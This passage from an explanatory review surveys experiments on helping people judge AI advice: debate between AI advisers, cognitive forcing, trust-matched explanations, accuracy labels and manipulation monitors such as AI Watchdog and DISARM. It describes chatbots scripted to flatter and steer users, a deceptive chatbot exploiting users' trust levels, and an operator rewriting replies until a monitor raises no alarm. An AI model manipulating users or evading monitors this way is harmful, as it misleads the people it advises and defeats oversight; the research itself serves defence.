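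Judges also had a better sense of how far to trust their own verdicts after a debate than after consultancy, where they heard only one side. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always claimed 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

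In these results, whether a debate is better than a single adviser depends on how often the adviser argues for the truth. Judges in Rahman and colleagues' data were right in about 84% of sessions where the consultant argued for the truth and 37% of those where it argued for a falsehood. At these rates, judges would do better with a consultant than with a debate if the consultant argued for the truth more than about 70% of the time. A debate is therefore the better choice for the woman if she is less than about 70% sure that a single adviser would argue for the right answer. She gives up some accuracy if the adviser is honest and well informed, but avoids a much larger loss if it is not.

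### A larger test with stronger debaters

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. The debates were about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. About half of the judges started with a false general belief, such as that these aircraft had never existed, that would likely lead them to misjudge more specific claims. Each judge saw only one debate, in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

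Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Carro and colleagues conclude that debate can correct people's prior beliefs. But the debate group started below 50%, so its judges could have gained almost 9 points by abandoning their beliefs and guessing. With about 90 judges, a final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that debate weakens false beliefs than that it leads people to the truth.

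Judges who were unsure at the start seemed to gain slightly more from debate, but this could be due to chance. Judges' confidence after the debate was more informative. Of all judges who had read a debate on the claim in question, 61% were right, compared with 74% of those who were at least 75% confident. This is encouraging for the woman, who could act on a debate if it leaves her fairly sure and otherwise look for more evidence.

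Combining several judges' verdicts also helped. Carro and colleagues put judges into groups and weighted their votes by confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% after).

The woman might prefer to have another AI judge the debate. Results with AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. In groups of three copies of the same model, an outvoted judge gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one. Like the agreeing advisers, identical judges provide little protection against a shared mistake.

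### When the judge can no longer follow

The second chess game prompted what is probably the main objection to debate. Max's advisers could not usefully discuss more than the next move or two with him, so they argued about general strategy. The liars could appeal to sound principles as easily as the honest adviser could, and the right move depended on details that Max couldn't follow. If this happens whenever the skill gap between advisers and judge is large enough, debate will fail in the cases where people most need it.

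Supporters of debate reply that the judge does not have to follow the whole argument. Each debater can attack the weakest step in the other's case until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle. In Goldman's terms, the debate turns an esoteric question into an exoteric one. Two chatbots might disagree about how two funds will perform over 20 years. If one then says that the other has ignored a 3% exit fee, the woman can check the prospectus.

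This works only if the honest debater can find the faulty step. A dishonest one might build an argument so long and tangled that even an equally able opponent knows it is wrong but can't say where. Carro and colleagues cite a possible remedy from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in which one AI breaks a claim into smaller ones and another estimates how likely each is to be true. The result is theoretical, and tests would have to show whether people can use the method.

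Another reply is that debate is useful only when the debaters have some advantage over the judge. In the earlier experiments that Carro and colleagues review, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Without such an advantage, it did not consistently beat judges who answered alone. But an honest debater can easily make up for a hidden text by quoting the relevant passage, while a strong chess player often has no such passage to show a beginner. The claims that Carro and colleagues used were also ones an ordinary reader could understand. Neither study therefore shows how large the debaters' advantage can become before debate stops helping the judge.

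A debater can learn to exploit a judge's predictable weaknesses, however skilled the judge is. Voudouris and colleagues argue that varied juries could reduce this risk, since an argument that fools one kind of person may not fool another. The gains from voting are consistent with that, although they may just reflect individual mistakes averaging out.

Debate also relies on one of the two sides being right. If the chatbots of two rival banks argue over whose fund is better, each has a good reason to find hidden charges in the other's fund, and a customer can check what they find. But neither has a reason to tell her about a third fund that is cheaper than both.

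## Warnings, explanations and other aids to judgement

A debate needs a second adviser with a reason to look for the first one's mistakes. The woman choosing a fund may have only one chatbot, but designers can still change how she receives its advice. They can make her think before accepting it, tell her how reliable the chatbot has been, or warn her when it seems to be steering her.

Most such aids make people follow less wrong advice, but some do so only by making them more suspicious of all advice.

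### Slowing the decision down

Designers call an aid cognitive forcing if it requires a person to think before accepting the AI's advice. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, may have to name a second possible illness before settling on the first.

The simplest aid is to have people answer before they see the advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, point out that experiments can produce artificially high over-reliance when they show the advice together with the question. But experiments that make participants answer first may understate how often people follow wrong advice in ordinary life, because people seldom answer first there.

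Some aids make people look for faults in the advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people had to consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong. This reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people tended to find the most effective versions frustrating.

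In one experiment, 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task and then the draft it produced. Before seeing the draft, some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to imagine how the result would change if a key step were different, and some did both. Identifying assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and took no more mental effort. Doing both exercises was no better and may have been worse. Participants nevertheless thought the what-if exercise was more helpful, so a company that chose aids based on users' preferences might choose the wrong one.

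A designer can also make people wait. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, had people answer science questions with an AI's help and rate their trust in it after each one. When trust was above 8 out of 10, some participants had to wait ten seconds after seeing the next piece of advice. They relied on the AI more appropriately and got more answers right. When trust was low, other participants saw the message "AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the advice appeared, so they had no advice to think about during the delay. This delay did not help. Each group had only 30 people.

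Forcing techniques do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three such techniques failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of how likely psychiatric patients were to become violent. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites findings that forcing can increase over-reliance, and that doctors grow tired of frequent alerts.

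### Explanations that adapt to trust

Srinivasan and Thomason's main experiments varied the explanations people saw. Participants answered science questions or, if they were doctors, diagnosed patients from a list of symptoms. For each of 30 problems, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, answered again and then learned the correct answer.

Trust had a large effect on whether the doctors accepted the AI's diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

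The researchers tried to counteract both tendencies. When trust was below 5 out of 10, the AI gave reasons for its answer. When trust was above 8, it gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. Explanations given at these moments reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Constant explanations helped less, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate.

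A smaller test used a real language model, Llama 3.1. It covers cases where the participant and the model at first disagreed and trust was low or high:

| | Ordinary advice | Explanations matched to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Participants' accuracy | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Across all these cases, the gap between the share of right advice people followed and the share of wrong advice they followed grew from about 17 percentage points to 32. Suspicion alone would not produce this improvement in judgement. The way the model found its counter-arguments may have contributed. It answered each question ten times and could argue against its main answer only if at least one attempt had reached the other answer, so a counter-argument was a sign that the model had been unsure.

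The explanations may not account for all of the improvement in the main experiments, because people who saw supporting explanations also had to wait 15 seconds before answering. Participants also learned the correct answer after every problem, which rarely happens outside a laboratory. The AI's information about their trust came only from their own reports. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the record of answers instead, their methods were poor at spotting moments of high or low trust.

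An honest chatbot could use this method to correct a user's misplaced trust, but a deceptive one could use the same information to argue hardest when she had doubts and save its worst advice for when she had none. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against such misuse. The user would be safer if somebody other than the chatbot's operator supplied the counter-arguments.

### Three aids compared

Bo and colleagues compared three aids. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that could be good or bad, and answered again. Some saw the advice with a disclaimer about relying on it, some saw it with the model's uncertain words highlighted, and others saw only reasoning that led towards an answer without stating it.

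The aids mostly made people more suspicious. Over-reliance fell, but people also made less use of good advice, so appropriate reliance generally did not improve. The disclaimer improved appropriate reliance on the logic questions but not on the jars. Highlighting had the least effect and gave people a worse impression of the advice. Leaving out the answer made people better at keeping their own right answers, but they took significantly longer. In some conditions, participants gained more confidence after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one.

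Disclaimers are easy to add, so the result on the logic questions is encouraging, but it came from only two questions. Blanchard and colleagues, however, describe a study in which the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnoses. They see more promise in telling people where a particular AI tends to fail, which improved both checking and reliance in three kinds of task. "This chatbot often has out-of-date fund charges" gives the woman something specific to look up, whereas a general warning applies equally to every sentence she reads.

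### Telling people how good an adviser is

Designers can also publish an adviser's accuracy. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested this with transcripts from a 1950s American game show. Three contestants each claimed to be the same person, and the two impostors earned money by fooling the judges. Participants read five transcripts and guessed who was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guess for each transcript and could switch to it. The AI was right about one, two or three of the five, depending on the group, and only some participants knew its accuracy.

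The worst AI adviser was right only 20% of the time. Participants who did not know this followed it often enough to do significantly worse than they had alone, but telling them its accuracy prevented this decline. The best adviser, right 60% of the time, helped people whether or not they knew its accuracy. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute the difference to people's assumption that the AI would be fairly good at detecting lies, which meant they learned something new from the accuracy figure only when the AI was bad.

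In principle, people could make better use of the figure. If an adviser picks the right one of three contestants only 20% of the time, someone who chooses at random between the other two will be right 40% of the time. But the experiment only allowed people to keep their own guess or take the AI's.

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) examines disclosure that is true but incomplete. In each of 30 rounds, 330 participants either judged a skin image, loan application or hotel review themselves or handed the decision to one of ten AI systems. Sound systems were right 90% of the time and defective ones 15%. Some participants saw an accuracy label for each system. The label showed high accuracy for all sound systems and a third of the defective ones, much as a poor product can do well on a published test. The table shows how informative the label was at these rates.

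| Defective systems in the ten | Chance that a system with a high label is sound | AI right if chosen at random | AI right if chosen by label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 67% | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 25% | 23% | 34% |

Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. With six defective systems, people would therefore do worse by following a system without a label than by deciding alone, but better by following one with a high label. With nine, they should ignore even the systems with high labels.

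Participants used the labels to pick better systems. This gave them about 1.2 more correct answers per ten decisions when three of the ten systems were defective, and 0.8 more when six were. When nine were defective, any gain could have been due to chance. The labels did not change how often people handed decisions over to the systems. Another group could see exactly which system was sound, but still gave it only 57.7% of their decisions.

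The labels helped people tell good advisers from bad ones, which most aids do not, but people were still generally reluctant to use a good one. The labels would also help the woman less, because she could not use an accuracy figure to detect an adviser that is right about everything except the decisions where deception is profitable. Erlei and colleagues also note that sellers have an incentive to publish only the favourable measurements.

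### Tools that watch the conversation

A warning tied to a particular sentence could reveal differences that an average hides. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built AI Watchdog, an animated dog that sits beside a chat window and barks when a separate AI model detects manipulation. They hired 150 people to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation with a chatbot that manipulated them in ten of its 28 replies. For instance, it might flatter them, or describe one hotel warmly and another in a single flat sentence. Participants faced a choice after each manipulation.

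| Group (30 people each) | Followed the chatbot's steering |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Briefing on manipulation beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warning at the time, easy to dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning at the time, written reply required | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warning made a difference that chance could not easily explain. When choosing a hotel, half of the people without help picked the one that cost more and had lower ratings, compared with 13% of those with the warning. Having to write a reply stopped the conversation each time but added no detectable benefit.

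The warnings do not seem to have made people more aware of manipulation. Participants could flag any reply they found manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and no group noticed reliably more manipulation than the others. Perhaps the warning just interrupted people long enough for them to compare two hotels. Its effect on how people respond to good advice is unknown, because these figures cover only the choices where the chatbot was steering people.

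People who notice manipulation may still go along with it. They flagged the chatbot most often when it claimed human memories or feelings, yet they went along with it 73.3% of the time in those cases. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a shopping experiment in which fewer than a quarter of people noticed that an AI was steering them, and a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the effect of the steering. In another experiment, people who recognised the steering often still chose the promoted product.

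*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect with more detailed warnings. Its 488 participants asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. For about half of them, an interface called DISARM interrupted the conversation after the third reply with a warning that the chatbot might be manipulative. It also labelled manipulative replies, and users could click to see the tactic, the exact words and the incentive behind them.

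People's beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's aim without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction. DISARM lowered people's trust in the chatbot's intentions by 0.84 standard deviations, but their intention to act on its advice by only 0.52. Some people evidently thought worse of the chatbot but still meant to use what it had told them.

People also rarely challenged the chatbot's motives. Of 1,927 messages they sent with DISARM running, 4.6% did so, while 28.4% disputed what the chatbot had said and 40.5% went along with it.

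Every participant in this experiment had a manipulative chatbot, so it can't show whether DISARM helped people tell manipulative chatbots from honest ones. A tool that falsely accused an honest chatbot might have turned people against good advice just as effectively. Warnings reduced the influence of bad advice in both experiments, but neither established how they would affect the influence of good advice.

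### When an AI accuses someone of lying

People may also disregard accurate warnings. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people read accounts of car accidents, operations and missed deadlines, half of them false. Each account came with a verdict from a supposed AI lie detector, on a scale from certainly a lie to certainly true. The detector was right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other.

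When the AI called an account a lie, people rated the account on average 19 points out of 100 closer to the truthful end than the AI did, whereas their ratings were only 5 points closer to the deceptive end when it called an account true. People departed further from the AI's accusations when it was more confident in them.

Part of that last result may come from the scale. A very confident verdict sits near one end, so anyone who disagrees at all has a long way to move. But people also discarded useful information. Loconte and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen true account would get a more truthful rating than a randomly chosen false one. The figure was 90% for the accurate detector and 76% for the people it was helping.

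They suggest that people believe others by default and are reluctant to call anyone a liar. Overconfidence also played a part, since people who thought they could beat the AI departed further from its verdicts. Similarly, in an earlier study they cite, an algorithm was right 69% of the time on its own, but the final decisions were no better than chance once people could overrule it.

Disbelieving an accusation is often sensible when lies are rare, because most accusations are then wrong. Here, however, half of the accounts were lies and the better detector was nearly always right. People may not defend a chatbot in the same way, since calling it dishonest hurts nobody's feelings and DISARM's users readily thought worse of theirs. AI Watchdog avoided outright accusations by naming the suspected tactic and prompting people to think again.

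Loconte and colleagues describe another experiment in which people who chose to consult a lie detector followed its accusations more often than people who were shown its verdicts without asking for them. Warnings may therefore work better on people who install the tool themselves, although those who chose the lie detector may have been more suspicious to begin with.

### Trusting the warning system

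A warning system is itself an adviser. If the woman can't tell whether to believe a chatbot, she may have no better reason to believe a second AI that says the chatbot is misleading her. Adding a third system to check the second would raise the same problem. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite evidence that a faulty monitor can lead people away from accurate information.

The monitor can be independent of the chatbot it checks. AI Watchdog runs on a separate model with published weights, so a bank that operated the chatbot would not control it. This removes one motive for deception but not all of them, since a rival bank could offer a free monitor that warns users against other banks' funds. An independently owned monitor may also make the same mistakes as the chatbot, because language models from different companies share many errors.

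DISARM's warnings were not independent of the chatbot. The chatbot planned its tactic before writing each reply, and the interface took its labels from that plan, which a deceptive operator would be unlikely to publish. When Smith and colleagues tried to label replies from the text alone, the AI they used barely agreed with human judges, and the two judges agreed only moderately with each other. The 78% reduction therefore shows what accurate warnings could achieve if somebody could produce them without the chatbot's cooperation.

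An investor using a chatbot for advice does not need to trust a warning she can check. If a monitor flags a sentence for omitting the exit fee, she can look in the prospectus and no longer has to rely on the monitor. If the warning is that the chatbot has a hidden incentive, she has to trust the monitor. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five experiments, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Blanchard and colleagues likewise find that aids are more dependable when they make checking easier.

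The third reply is that somebody can measure how often a monitor is wrong. For people who saw the dismissible warning, AI Watchdog missed about 1.3 of the ten scripted manipulations and wrongly flagged about 4.1 of the 18 other replies. Roughly two-thirds of its alarms were correct, which is good enough to be useful.

But more than a third of that chatbot's replies were manipulative. Suppose a typical chatbot manipulates users in one reply out of 100. At the same error rates, AI Watchdog would catch about nine of the ten manipulations in 1,000 replies and raise about 224 false alarms. Only 4% of its alarms would be right, and most users would soon learn to ignore them. AI Watchdog could also miss more manipulations if a deceptive operator rewrote the chatbot's replies until they triggered no alarms.

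These replies work best if the woman treats an alarm as a reason to look something up, not as a verdict. A false alarm then takes up a few minutes of her time instead of making her miss a good fund. She should be more careful when there is no alarm, because Smith and colleagues worry that a protective tool may reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot.

### What a user can do alone

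Several of these aids need no special software. The woman can write down which fund she would choose, and why, before she asks the AI. Cognitive forcing experiments support committing to a view first, but most of them tested advisers that made honest errors. She should keep the note to herself, because an AI that flatters her would recommend the fund she had already chosen.

Someone who gets investment advice from a chatbot can list the assumptions behind it, such as that she won't need the money for ten years. Ghosh and colleagues' experiment supports this for writing plans, but nobody seems to have tested it on financial advice. She can also wait before acting, especially when she feels sure of the chatbot. The evidence for waiting comes from ten-second delays on science questions. Waiting overnight would give her time to read the prospectus, but its effect on such decisions is untested.

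Arguing with an AI adviser may help people resist deception. In the DISARM experiment, people who more often disputed the chatbot's claims or expressed disbelief moved less towards its aim, while those who went along with it moved more. The links were weak, and people who were hard to persuade may simply have argued more. Asking for specific figures or for the other side of the case was even less clearly linked to resistance. Such requests are still worth making. An investor who is advised to buy a fund, for example, can check a specific figure, but she should get the case against the fund from a different adviser, since a deceptive chatbot would write a weak one.

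Opening the cited pages has better, though not conclusive, support from the experiment with the invented AI Theta.

She can also mix in questions whose answers she already knows. Suppose she looks up the charges of five funds, then asks the chatbot about those five and five others, and it misstates two of the ten. If it cannot tell which five she looked up, she has a 78% chance of catching at least one false figure. Feedback experiments show that people rely less on an adviser once they see it fail, but researchers do not seem to have tested whether ordinary users can check a chatbot this way. Her test questions should cover the operator's own funds and look like real requests, but they cannot expose lies about things she cannot look up.

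Someone who catches a chatbot giving a false figure that favours its operator may do best to stop asking it about funds. Smith and colleagues suggest that leaving is sometimes safer than resisting, and that a person can start a new conversation, try another system or ask a human. Their experiment could not show how many people would have left, because every participant had to send at least seven messages.
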